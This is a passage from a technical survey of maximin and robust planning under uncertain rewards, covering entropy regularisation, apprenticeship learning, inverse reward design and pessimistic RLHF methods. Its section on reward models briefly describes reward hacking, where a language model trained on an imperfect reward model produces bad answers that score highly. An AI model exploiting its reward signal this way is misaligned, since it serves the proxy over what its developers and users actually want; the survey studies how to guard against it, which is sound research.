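$$\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\Big[\frac{\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)}{\tau}-\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{u(a)}\Big]\ \le\ \ln\sum_a u(a)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)}{\tau}\Big)\ \le\ 0 .$$

The expected loss per visit is therefore at most the KL penalty. If the policy gives every action a positive probability, the reward $\hat r(s,a)-\tau\ln\big(\pi(a \mid s)/u(a)\big)$ is in the set and makes the loss equal to the penalty. Maximising the nominal return minus the penalty is therefore the same as maximising the lowest return over the set. The proof also works for any other reference policy $u$ that gives every action a positive probability, so it applies to the penalties discussed later for deviating from a reference language model.

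*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates the result with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1. With $\tau=1$, the agent plays the better action with probability 0.73. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62. Both rewards are then 1.62, so the agent gains nothing by changing its policy. Always playing the better action would guarantee only 1.31.

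Eysenbach and Levine concluded that an entropy-regularised agent is not robust to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, attribute this conclusion to the use of entropy instead of a divergence. Using entropy corresponds to setting $u(a)=1$ for every action, which raises all rewards in the set by $\tau\ln|A|$. The nominal reward then lies outside the set, and the shift grows with $\tau$, so stronger regularisation appears to make the agent less robust. Normalising $u$ to a probability distribution puts the nominal reward back in the set and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

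### Errors that the entropy set excludes

The exponential condition is much more restrictive than a ball. No reward in the set is more than $\tau\ln|A|$ below its estimate, and by Jensen's inequality, the plain average of the rewards over the actions in a state can't be below the average of their estimates. The adversary can make some actions worse only by making others better, so the guarantee doesn't cover a state where the estimate is too high for every action.

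In the two-state example, B has only one action, so the set contains no reward with $b$ below 4. With $\tau=1$, the agent stays with probability 0.23, nearly the same as with the ball of radius 2, but the entropy calculation gives a guarantee of 3.57. If $a=1$ as estimated and $b$ is actually 2, the agent earns 2, which is below that guarantee. The ball's guarantee of 1.23 still holds, because this reward is on the edge of the ball.

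Eysenbach and Levine's own set is larger, because the limit applies to an average over the states that the policy visits. An adversary can lower every reward in one state if it raises rewards in other states to compensate. This extra freedom doesn't reduce the minimum, since the gains cancel the losses for the policy in question. The set also changes with the policy, so it can't represent what a planner knows about the reward. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that they haven't established how it relates to more standard sets.

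One experiment tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks by scoring policies under the worst-case reward $\hat r-\ln\pi$. Standard and entropy-regularised learning both earned high nominal returns, but only entropy-regularised learning did well under the worst-case reward. The expected value of $-\ln\pi$ is the policy's entropy, so the worst-case score is exactly the objective that the entropy-regularised agent maximises, and the test was bound to favour it. The result shows that the algorithm optimises well, but gives no separate evidence that its policies survive realistic errors in the reward.

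*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for every reward set, some reward function makes the entropy-regularised policy maximin for that set. Given a maximin policy $\pi^*$, the construction assigns each action a reward of $\ln\pi^*(a \mid s)$. For the ball of radius 2, the rewards are $\ln0.22$ for staying and $\ln0.78$ for going. As the paper acknowledges, the planner has to solve the maximin problem before it can write down these rewards, although it could then reuse them.

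## Rewards inferred from demonstrations and from a designer's proxy

A planner without a usable estimate of the reward may still have demonstrations of the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers which rewards would explain them. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so the result is a set of rewards, and the planner can look for the maximin policy for that set.

Most of this work assumes that someone can list what the reward depends on, but not how much each item counts. The reward is then a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, with unknown weights $w$. For a driver, the features might be speed, collisions and leaving the road. If we write

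$$\Psi(\mu)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

for a policy's expected discounted feature totals, its return is $w\cdot\Psi(\mu)$. This is linear in $\mu$ and in $w$, so the earlier results carry over with weights in place of rewards.

### What a demonstration leaves open

An expert with frequencies $\mu_E$ is optimal under the weights $w$ if

$$w\cdot\Psi(\mu_E)\ \ge\ w\cdot\Psi(\mu)\qquad\text{for every }\mu\in\mathcal{Q}.$$

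Multiplying $w$ by a positive number doesn't affect these inequalities, and $w=0$ satisfies all of them. The weights that explain the expert therefore form a cone with its tip at zero.

In the two-state example, we can treat $a$ and $b$ as the weights. If an expert goes to B at once, we can infer only that $b\ge2a$. This half-plane contains the rewards $(-n,-2n)$ for every positive $n$, under which all policies return $-2n$, so every policy has a security level of minus infinity.

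Suppose we also watch an expert in a second version of the problem, where "go" works only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Always trying to go earns $2b/3$ there. If this expert stays, then $2a\ge 2b/3$, so $b$ lies between $2a$ and $3a$. Neither reward can now be negative, so no policy earns less than 0. But $a=b=0$ is still possible, and every policy then earns 0. Every policy's security level is therefore 0, so maximin can't choose between them.

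The planner has to fix the scale of the rewards, and how it does so can determine which policy it chooses. Suppose it acts in a third version, where "go" works with probability 2/3. Always staying then earns $2a$, and always trying to go earns $0.8b$. The planner can choose between the two by tossing a weighted coin at the start. The last two columns give the best probability of choosing to always stay under each criterion.

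| Scale | Possible rewards $(a,b)$ | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$ | $(1,2)$ to $(1,3)$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| $a+b=1$ | $(1/3,2/3)$ to $(1/4,3/4)$ | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| $b=1$ | $(1/2,1)$ to $(1/3,1)$ | 0 | 0.60 |

Each row contains the same information, that $b$ is two to three times $a$. The planner stays if $a$ is fixed, because the worst case is then a low $b$, and goes if $b$ is fixed, because the worst case is then a low $a$. Minimax regret also depends on the scale, but much less in this example.

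The scale matters less in the expert's own environment. If the expert is optimal for every reward in the set, no policy earns more than the expert's under any of them, so copying the expert is a maximin policy. Maximin planning can improve on copying only if the expert may be suboptimal or the planner faces a different environment.

### Beating the expert on every feature

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This fixes the scale and excludes $w=0$. It also means that the designer has to know the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. They keep all such weights in the set, including those under which the expert performs badly, and use the demonstration to set the zero point:

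$$v^*=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \min_{w}\ w\cdot\big(\Psi(\mu)-\Psi(\mu_E)\big).$$

The minimum is reached when all the weight is on a single feature, so $v^*$ is the largest margin by which a policy can beat the expert on every feature at once. It can't be negative, because the apprentice could copy the expert and get a margin of 0. If it is positive, the apprentice does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

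An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matches the expert's feature totals. Syed and Schapire point out that this guarantees the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, but also keeps it from doing much better.

In the two-state example, the feature totals are $x$ for staying and $1-x/2$ for B. Any change from the expert's $x$ raises one total and lowers the other, so $v^*=0$ and the apprentice has to copy the expert. Without an expert, Syed and Schapire replace $\Psi(\mu_E)$ with zero, which gives ordinary maximin planning. The agent then chooses $x=2/3$ by tossing a fair coin at each visit to A.

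A designer who doesn't know a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. No policy can beat the expert on both, so if the designer does this for every feature, the apprentice can only match the expert. Any improvement over the expert therefore comes from what the designer knows about the signs.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Syed and Schapire solve the game without listing the policies:

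1. Give each feature a weight of $1/k$.
2. Find an optimal policy for the current weights and compute its feature totals.
3. Multiply the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{g_i}$ and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Here $g_i$ is the policy's lead over the expert on feature $i$, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$.
4. After $T$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, pick one of the $T$ policies at random and follow it throughout.

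Since $\beta$ is below 1, weight shifts to the features on which the apprentice does worst. Each round's policy is a best reply to the current weights, so its weighted lead is at least $v^*$. The update rule ensures that the weighted lead, averaged over all rounds, exceeds the average lead on any single feature by at most a small error. The final mixture therefore leads the expert on every feature by at least $v^*$ minus that error.

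For a total error of $\varepsilon$, with exact planning and long enough demonstrations, it suffices to run

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{9\ln k}{2\,(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\quad\text{rounds, where }\varepsilon'=\varepsilon/3 .$$

With 10 features, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 9,326 rounds. Going from 10 to 1,000 features only triples the number of rounds, whereas the corresponding bound for Abbeel and Ng's method grows like $k\ln k$. The bound on the number of demonstrations is also logarithmic in $k$. For 10 features and 95% confidence, it is about 10,800 trajectories.

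Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's in a simulation of a three-lane highway. The simulation's features rewarded driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Matching the expert | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | fast, 1.1 collisions per second | same as expert | fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Bad | slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-roads per second | same as expert | medium speed, no collisions or off-roads |
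| None | – | – | medium speed, no collisions or off-roads |

The apprentice was much safer than the bad expert, but it drove the same way as the apprentice with no expert. The demonstrations seem to have added nothing in that case, since the features already marked collisions as bad.

### The same game as a linear program

The apprenticeship game has only $k$ extreme reward functions, one for each feature, so it fits the earlier linear program for a short list of rewards, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. The program maximises a margin $B$ subject to the flow constraints and to $B\le\Psi_i(\mu)-\Psi_i(\mu_E)$ for every feature $i$.

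One call to a solver gives a stationary policy. The multiplicative-weights mixture can also be made stationary by averaging the frequencies of its $T$ policies and dividing as usual.

Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's return on gridworlds divided into regions, with one feature per region. The linear program was faster than every version of the multiplicative-weights algorithm. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 regions, it took 11 seconds, while a version that used policy iteration took 1,402. The gap was much smaller on a 256 × 256 grid with 64 regions, at 589 seconds against 1,470.

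But the linear program found worse policies when the expert was far from optimal. In the driving simulation, each of three experts was the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the others. With randomly drawn true weights, the expert who excelled at speed had an average return of 8.25, the linear program's apprentice 8.84 and the multiplicative-weights apprentice 9.83. The order was the same for the other two experts. (Weights that sum to 1 can't give an average above 6.67 here, so this test must have used a larger scale.)

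No policy can beat such an expert on its best feature, so $v^*=0$. Every policy that is at least as good as the expert on all three features is then an optimal solution, and the solver may return any of them. A second linear program could choose among them by maximising the average lead over the expert.

### Planning against every reward that explains the expert

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, use demonstrations to narrow the reward set. They assume that the expert's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and keep all the weights between −1 and 1 for which this is true:

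$$R=\{w\in[-1,1]^k:\ w\cdot\Psi(\mu_E)\ \ge\ w\cdot\Psi(\mu)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for all }\mu\in\mathcal{Q}\}.$$

The planner then maximises its lowest return over this set, without subtracting the expert's return. The test environment may differ from the expert's as long as it uses the same features. Several experts can demonstrate the task in different environments, and the planner keeps only the weights consistent with all their demonstrations.

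Huang and colleagues contrast their criterion with apprenticeship learning in an example with two routes. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one basic reward function and 70 under the other. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With $\varepsilon=25$, both reward functions and all their averages are consistent with the expert's choice. The bottom route is best under their criterion because it guarantees 90 rather than 70, but an apprentice who must never do worse than the expert has to take the top route. Minimizing the maximum regret means taking the top route with probability 1/3.

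The top route is never more than 20 worse than the bottom one under these averages. An allowance of 25 therefore excludes none of them, and the demonstration has no effect on the maximin planner's choice. The example also depends on averaging the two reward functions. The formal definition of $R$ allows both weights to be −1, which makes the top route worth −170 and the bottom route −180, so the maximin planner would take the top route.

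### Computing a policy from implicit constraints

The definition of $R$ contains one inequality for every policy, far too many to list. But a planner can check a given $w$ by solving the expert's MDP with the reward given by $w$. If the best return exceeds the expert's by more than $\varepsilon$, then $w$ violates the optimal policy's inequality. A procedure that either accepts a point or returns an inequality the point violates is called a separation oracle.

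The ellipsoid method can solve a linear program using only such an oracle. It encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and shrinks the ellipsoid each time the oracle returns an inequality. Huang and colleagues prove that this method finds the maximin policy in polynomial time, given a polynomial-time MDP solver, but they consider it too slow in practice.

If the planner has the transition probabilities of the expert's environment written down, it doesn't need an oracle. By the value program, the expert is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal exactly if some values $v$ satisfy

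$$\sum_s p_0(s)v(s)\le w\cdot\Psi(\mu_E)+\varepsilon,\qquad v(s)\ge w\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a .$$

These inequalities are linear in $w$ and $v$ together, so the duality argument used for polytopes gives a single linear program for the policy, with an extra variable for each state-action pair in the expert's environment.

For problems where the planner has only an MDP solver, Huang and colleagues use a method called follow the perturbed leader. In each round, the planner adds up all the weights the adversary has chosen so far, adds random noise, and finds the best policy for the result. The adversary does the same with the planner's past feature totals and picks the worst weights in $R$. The noise prevents each player from reacting too predictably. After $T$ rounds, the planner mixes its policies equally. With probability at least $1-2\xi$, the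 mixture's guarantee falls short of the maximin value by at most

$$\frac{k^2\big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt T}.$$

This bound is weak for practical numbers of rounds. With 5 features, $T=5{,}000$ and $\xi=0.05$, it is about 4.6. The proof assumes that each feature total is at most 1. If the features only indicate the terrain, returns on that scale lie between −1 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a test with 25 features on a 50 × 50 grid, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes.

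### Terrain that the expert never crossed

In the main experiment, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to reach a goal on a 50 × 50 grid where a new type covered 20% of the cells. The maximin policy never entered the new terrain and otherwise preferred the same types as the expert. When each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the agent sometimes landed on the new terrain, but far less often than a baseline agent that assigned it a random reward between −1 and 0.

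The result follows from the definition of the reward set. The demonstration gives no information about the fifth terrain's weight, so the adversary can set it to the lowest value allowed. The agent would avoid the new terrain just as carefully if it were the best in the grid. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can find the cautious policy, but it does not show that caution was worth the reward the agent might give up.

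The published definition of $R$ also includes $w=0$, which gives an agent no reason to head for a goal. Huang and colleagues chose maps on which the agent can reach the goal under every consistent reward, so they presumably fixed the goal's reward at 10, which would also have fixed the scale.

A second test used CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Huang and colleagues added a blue zone to the left of the centre and a yellow zone to the right, with unknown rewards. The first expert demonstrated the task with only the blue zone present and avoided it, since it carried a penalty of 2 per step. An agent that learned from this expert stayed in a narrow strip between the two zones. The agent moved further to the right after it also learned from an expert who entered the yellow zone, which gave a reward of 2 per step. More demonstrations made the agent less cautious, as they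 should when they shrink the reward set. The MDP solver was approximate, and the published results include where the cart went but not its worst-case return.

### A proxy reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function instead of demonstrating the task, but they choose it with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt, so the written reward doesn't penalise the lava that the robot later meets. The paper suggests treating the written reward as a proxy that gives evidence about the true reward in the environment it was designed for.

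Let $\tilde\phi$ be the robot's expected feature totals when it optimises the proxy $\tilde w$ in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer with true weights $w$ chooses $\tilde w$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)$. The higher $\beta$ is, the better the designer is at choosing proxies that lead to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

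$$P(w \mid \tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have chosen.

No trajectory in the training environment crosses lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $Z(w)$. If the weights are independent under the prior, the posterior for this weight is the same as its prior. A robot that uses this posterior therefore learns nothing about lava from the proxy, even if the designer set that weight to a particular number.

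Computing $Z(w)$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate $Z(w)$ from a sample of proxies or treat the proxy's behaviour as if it were $\beta$ expert demonstrations. The second method reduces inferring a reward from a proxy to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### Planning for the worst sample

The robot draws weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. It can choose one worst sample for the whole trajectory or a new one at every step:

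$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ \sum_t w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{\xi}\ \sum_t\ \min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(s_t),$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory. Choosing at every step is more cautious, because it replaces the samples with a rectangular set.

In preliminary tests, choosing at every step worked much better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the small number of samples. Suppose there are two unseen terrains with independent weights and the robot has 20 samples. The chance that each terrain falls in the worst tenth of its range in at least one sample is 77%, but the chance that both do so in the same sample is only 18%. The extra caution therefore makes up for missing samples, which is a different problem from uncertainty about the true reward.

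Like any reward set, the samples also need a common zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of choosing it:

| What each sampled reward is compared with | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| The initial state | It tends to stay put when the samples disagree |
| The average features from training | It tries to reproduce what it would have experienced in training |
| The logarithm of the sum of $\exp(w_i\cdot\phi(\xi))$ over all trajectories | It looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every sample |

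The training features correspond to the expert's feature totals in the apprenticeship game, but come from a different environment. The logarithm is a smooth version of the best attainable return, so subtracting it is close to minimising regret. Comparing with training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

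### Results in Lavaland

The main experiment measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. In these simple versions, the risk-averse robot reliably avoided lava, while a robot that treated the proxy as the true reward did not.

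The harder versions had no indicator for lava and provided only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The designer forgot about lava and fitted a reward to examples of grass, dirt and target. The risk-averse robot still did well when the reward was a linear function of the measurements. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as one of the three known terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

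The experiment didn't measure how much reward the robot lost by being cautious, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expect asking the designer questions to be a better use of the posterior.

Later work still used a posterior over rewards but did not always plan for the worst case. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines separate proxies for several environments and maximises the expected reward, which is the same as planning with the average weights. If the prior for lava is centred on zero, a robot that plans this way treats lava as harmless and drives through it whenever that is shorter. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) uses risk-averse planning again, and its options include the worst case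 per state and per trajectory.

### When the true reward is outside the set

These methods are safe against rewards that the features can express. Syed and Schapire define the representation error $\varepsilon_R$ as the largest gap, over all states, between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of features. Their guarantee falls by up to $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, because the error can raise the expert's return and lower the apprentice's.

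Suppose lava is worth −1 and dirt 0, but the robot's features are the same for both. Every $w$ then gives them the same reward, so $\varepsilon_R$ is at least 0.5. With $\varepsilon_R=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the guarantee falls by 10, which is the full difference in value between staying on dirt forever and staying on lava forever. A maximin robot would therefore cross the lava as readily as the dirt. The lava experiments succeeded because the robot could perceive that lava was different, even without a name for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a linear reward on terrain colours would probably fail.

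A set of rewards sampled from the posterior can also miss the true reward. If the posterior is correct and we fix a policy before drawing 20 samples, the chance that the true reward is worse for that policy than all the samples is at most 1/21. But the planner uses the samples to pick the policy with the best worst case, which favours policies whose bad cases happen to be missing from the samples. Drawing new samples after choosing the policy would give a fairer estimate of its risk.

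Finally, the demonstrations may be worse than the planner assumes. In Huang and colleagues' method, if the expert falls short of the optimum by more than $\varepsilon$, the true weights are outside $R$ and the guarantee no longer holds. Raising $\varepsilon$ makes this less likely, but a large enough $\varepsilon$ makes the demonstrations uninformative, as in the example with two routes.

### Recent work on partially identified rewards

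Research since 2025 has paid more attention to measuring how much the data leave undetermined about the reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of feedback, whether a demonstration or a comparison, as a constraint on the reward and compute the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee for the task at hand. For planning, this loss is the minimax regret. If it is too high, the planner needs more data or has to accept a weaker kind of guarantee.

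Their algorithm has a simpler task, which is to estimate how much better one policy is than another. If the difference could be anything between two limits, the best estimate is the midpoint, and the error is at most half the range. In the third version of the two-state example, with $a+b=1$, always staying could earn anywhere from 0.10 less to 0.13 more than always trying to go. The best estimate is 0.02, with an error of up to 0.12, so the two demonstrations aren't enough to tell which policy is better.

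In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli criticise worst-case methods that limit every reward to between −1 and 1. They acknowledge that these methods need some bound, but it is unclear what bias this one introduces. The table at the start of this section shows how large the bound's effect can be for maximin. The methods they criticise minimise regret, which is also hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the average of a bounded set of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. This requires solving only an ordinary MDP, but it gives no worst-case guarantee. The average also depends on how the planner weights the rewards. They show that a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others before any data arrive.

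*Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers experts whose shortfall from the optimum lies between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$. A positive $L$ excludes $w=0$, since no policy falls short when all rewards are zero. But the shortfall is a convex function of the reward, so requiring it to be at least $L$ generally makes the set of rewards non-convex. The linear program for polytopes then no longer applies directly.

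Other researchers try to shrink the set of possible rewards before planning. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward has a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries, and tests the recovered rewards in a gridworld with different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines the reward parameters to a Euclidean ball and gathers demonstrations over several rounds under a finite set of dynamics. Demonstrations under new dynamics can reveal things about the reward that repeated demonstrations in one environment can't, as the unreliable "go" did in the two-state example.

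## Reward models learned from human comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two results than to demonstrate a task or write down a reward. Developers of language models use such choices to train a reward model, which scores possible answers to a prompt, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons scores some bad answers too highly, and training the language model on its scores makes those answers more common. This failure is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. A maximin planner guards against it by planning for the worst reward that still explains the comparisons reasonably well.

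### One prompt, one answer

Most of this research treats a language model's answer as a one-step decision. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and then the process ends. The frequency of a prompt-answer pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given that prompt, so the flow constraints only require the answer probabilities for each prompt to add up to 1.

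This leaves out how an answer affects the rest of a conversation, such as what the user asks next. Treating the answer as one action rather than a series of words loses nothing in principle, because adding a word to a text has a predictable result. But there are far too many possible answers to list, so nobody can write out the linear program. Researchers train a neural network instead.

The standard model of the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

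$$\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt. A difference of 1 in reward means that the better answer wins 73% of the time. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons can't reveal the zero point. They do reveal the scale, which perfect demonstrations leave open, because a 90% preference can only mean a difference of 2.2. This depends on people's mistakes following the model.

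### A confidence set for the reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,a)=w\cdot\phi(x,a)$. For a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. Let $z_i$ be the features of the chosen answer in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. The most likely weights $\hat w$ minimise

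$$\mathcal L(w)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\sigma(w\cdot z_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2\le B,\quad \sum_j w_j=0 .$$

Without the norm bound, an answer that won all its comparisons would get an infinite score, because raising its score would always improve the fit. The second constraint removes the unidentifiable constant when each answer has its own feature, because adding the same number to every weight then shifts all scores equally. With other features, that addition can change the differences between scores, in which case the constraint is an extra assumption about the reward.

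How precisely the comparisons determine the weights depends on the matrix $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^{\top}$, which records how much the compared answers differed in each direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid

$$(w-\hat w)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)(w-\hat w)\le\alpha^2,\qquad \alpha=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

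Here $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\lambda>0$ makes the matrix invertible. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, then $\kappa=1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. The published lemma has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof gives $2LB$. The proof shows that the minimum of $\mathcal L$ can't be far from the true weights, because the curvature of $\mathcal L$ is at least $\kappa\Sigma$ and its slope at the true weights is only sampling noise of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

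Labellers sometimes rank several answers at once. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting a ranking into pairs also gives a valid set, although using the likelihood of the whole ranking is more precise with enough data.

### The penalty for poorly covered answers

Write $\Psi(\pi)$ for the average features of a policy's answers. The maximin policy maximises the lowest value of $w\cdot(\Psi(\pi)-v)$ over the confidence set, where $v$ is a fixed reference vector. Let $q=\Psi(\pi)-v$ and $M=\Sigma+\lambda I$. Multiplying $w-\hat w$ by $M^{1/2}$ turns the ellipsoid into a Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$, so the earlier formula for a norm ball gives the guarantee

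$$\hat w\cdot q-\alpha\sqrt{q^{\top}M^{-1}q}.$$

The penalty is large in directions the data cover poorly. If the answers differ along some feature in only $k$ of the $n$ comparisons, the penalty for relying on that feature is of order $1/\sqrt k$, however large $n$ is. The limits on $w$ can only raise the guarantee.

If the true weights are in the set, the maximin policy earns at least its guarantee, which is at least as high as that of any other policy $\pi$. The true value of $\pi$ exceeds its guarantee by at most twice its penalty, so the maximin policy falls short of $\pi$ by at most that amount. The data therefore only need to cover one good policy well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor.

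### When the most likely reward misleads

Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four answers. The true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$ and $B=2$. Labellers choose between $a_1$ and $a_2$ in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons, and between $a_2$ and $a_3$ in the other. The second weight is therefore easy to learn, but only one choice gives information about the first.

With probability $\sigma(-1)=0.27$, that choice goes the wrong way and favours $a_2$. The likelihood then rises with the first weight until the norm bound stops it at 1.36. For very large $n$, the rewards are:

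| Answer | Features | True reward | Most likely reward | Lowest reward in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A planner that maximizes the most likely reward picks $a_1$ and loses 1 compared with $a_4$. Further comparisons of $a_1$ and $a_2$ don't reduce its average loss, which stays near 0.27. The published proof establishes a loss of at least 0.1. The maximin planner picks $a_4$, because one comparison leaves the first weight almost unknown while the second is known to be about 0.1.

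The proven radius is very large, though. For 95% confidence and $C=1$, the penalty on $a_4$ is about $706/\sqrt n$, so the planner chooses $a_4$ over $a_3$ only after about 50 million comparisons. In a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons, the maximin policy's loss shrank towards zero, so Zhu and colleagues presumably used a much smaller radius.

The example also favours pessimism because the poorly covered answers are bad. Suppose the true first weight is 1 instead of −1, so that $a_1$ is the best answer, with a reward of 1.1. The maximin planner still picks $a_4$ and loses 1 every time. Planning for the most likely reward picks $a_1$ with probability 0.73 and loses 0.27 on average.

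### Choosing the reference vector

The calculation above used $v=0$, which makes $a_3$ the reference, since its features are all zero. Zhu and colleagues introduce $v$ because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If two answers have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, comparing them gives no information about the first weight, and with $v=0$ both get a very large penalty. Setting $v=(1,0)$ removes the shared feature.

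They recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data, and remark that subtracting $v$ doesn't change the policy. That is true for a known reward but not for a maximin policy, as the baselines for demonstrations showed. In the four-answer example, the most common answer is $a_2$. Measured from $a_2$, $a_1$ is certain to be about 0.1 better, while $a_4$ could be 1.26 worse. The maximin planner therefore picks $a_1$ and loses 1 even when the single comparison is correct. The loss bound still holds, but it is useless here because the data poorly cover the difference between $a_4$ and $a_2$.

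### An adversary inside the training loss

For a large network, the ellipsoid is hard to compute. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the confidence set with a cost. The adversary may choose any reward in a class $\mathcal R$ but pays for fitting the comparisons badly:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

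The baseline policy $\pi_b$ sets the zero point of the reward, and the KL term keeps the new policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training. An answer unlike anything in the data is risky because the adversary can lower its reward without making the fit to the data much worse.

As before, we can swap max and min if $\mathcal R$ is compact and convex, since adding $\mathcal L$ keeps the objective convex in $r$. (The published condition is slightly weaker.) For a fixed $r$, the best policy is

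$$\pi_r(a \mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\ln Z_r(x)$. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}+\beta\ln Z_r(x),$$

and when we substitute this into the baseline term, $\ln Z_r$ cancels. Up to a constant, the remaining problem is to minimise

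$$-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\big[\ln\pi(a \mid x)\big]+\mathcal L\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised training loss on the baseline's answers. The second is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

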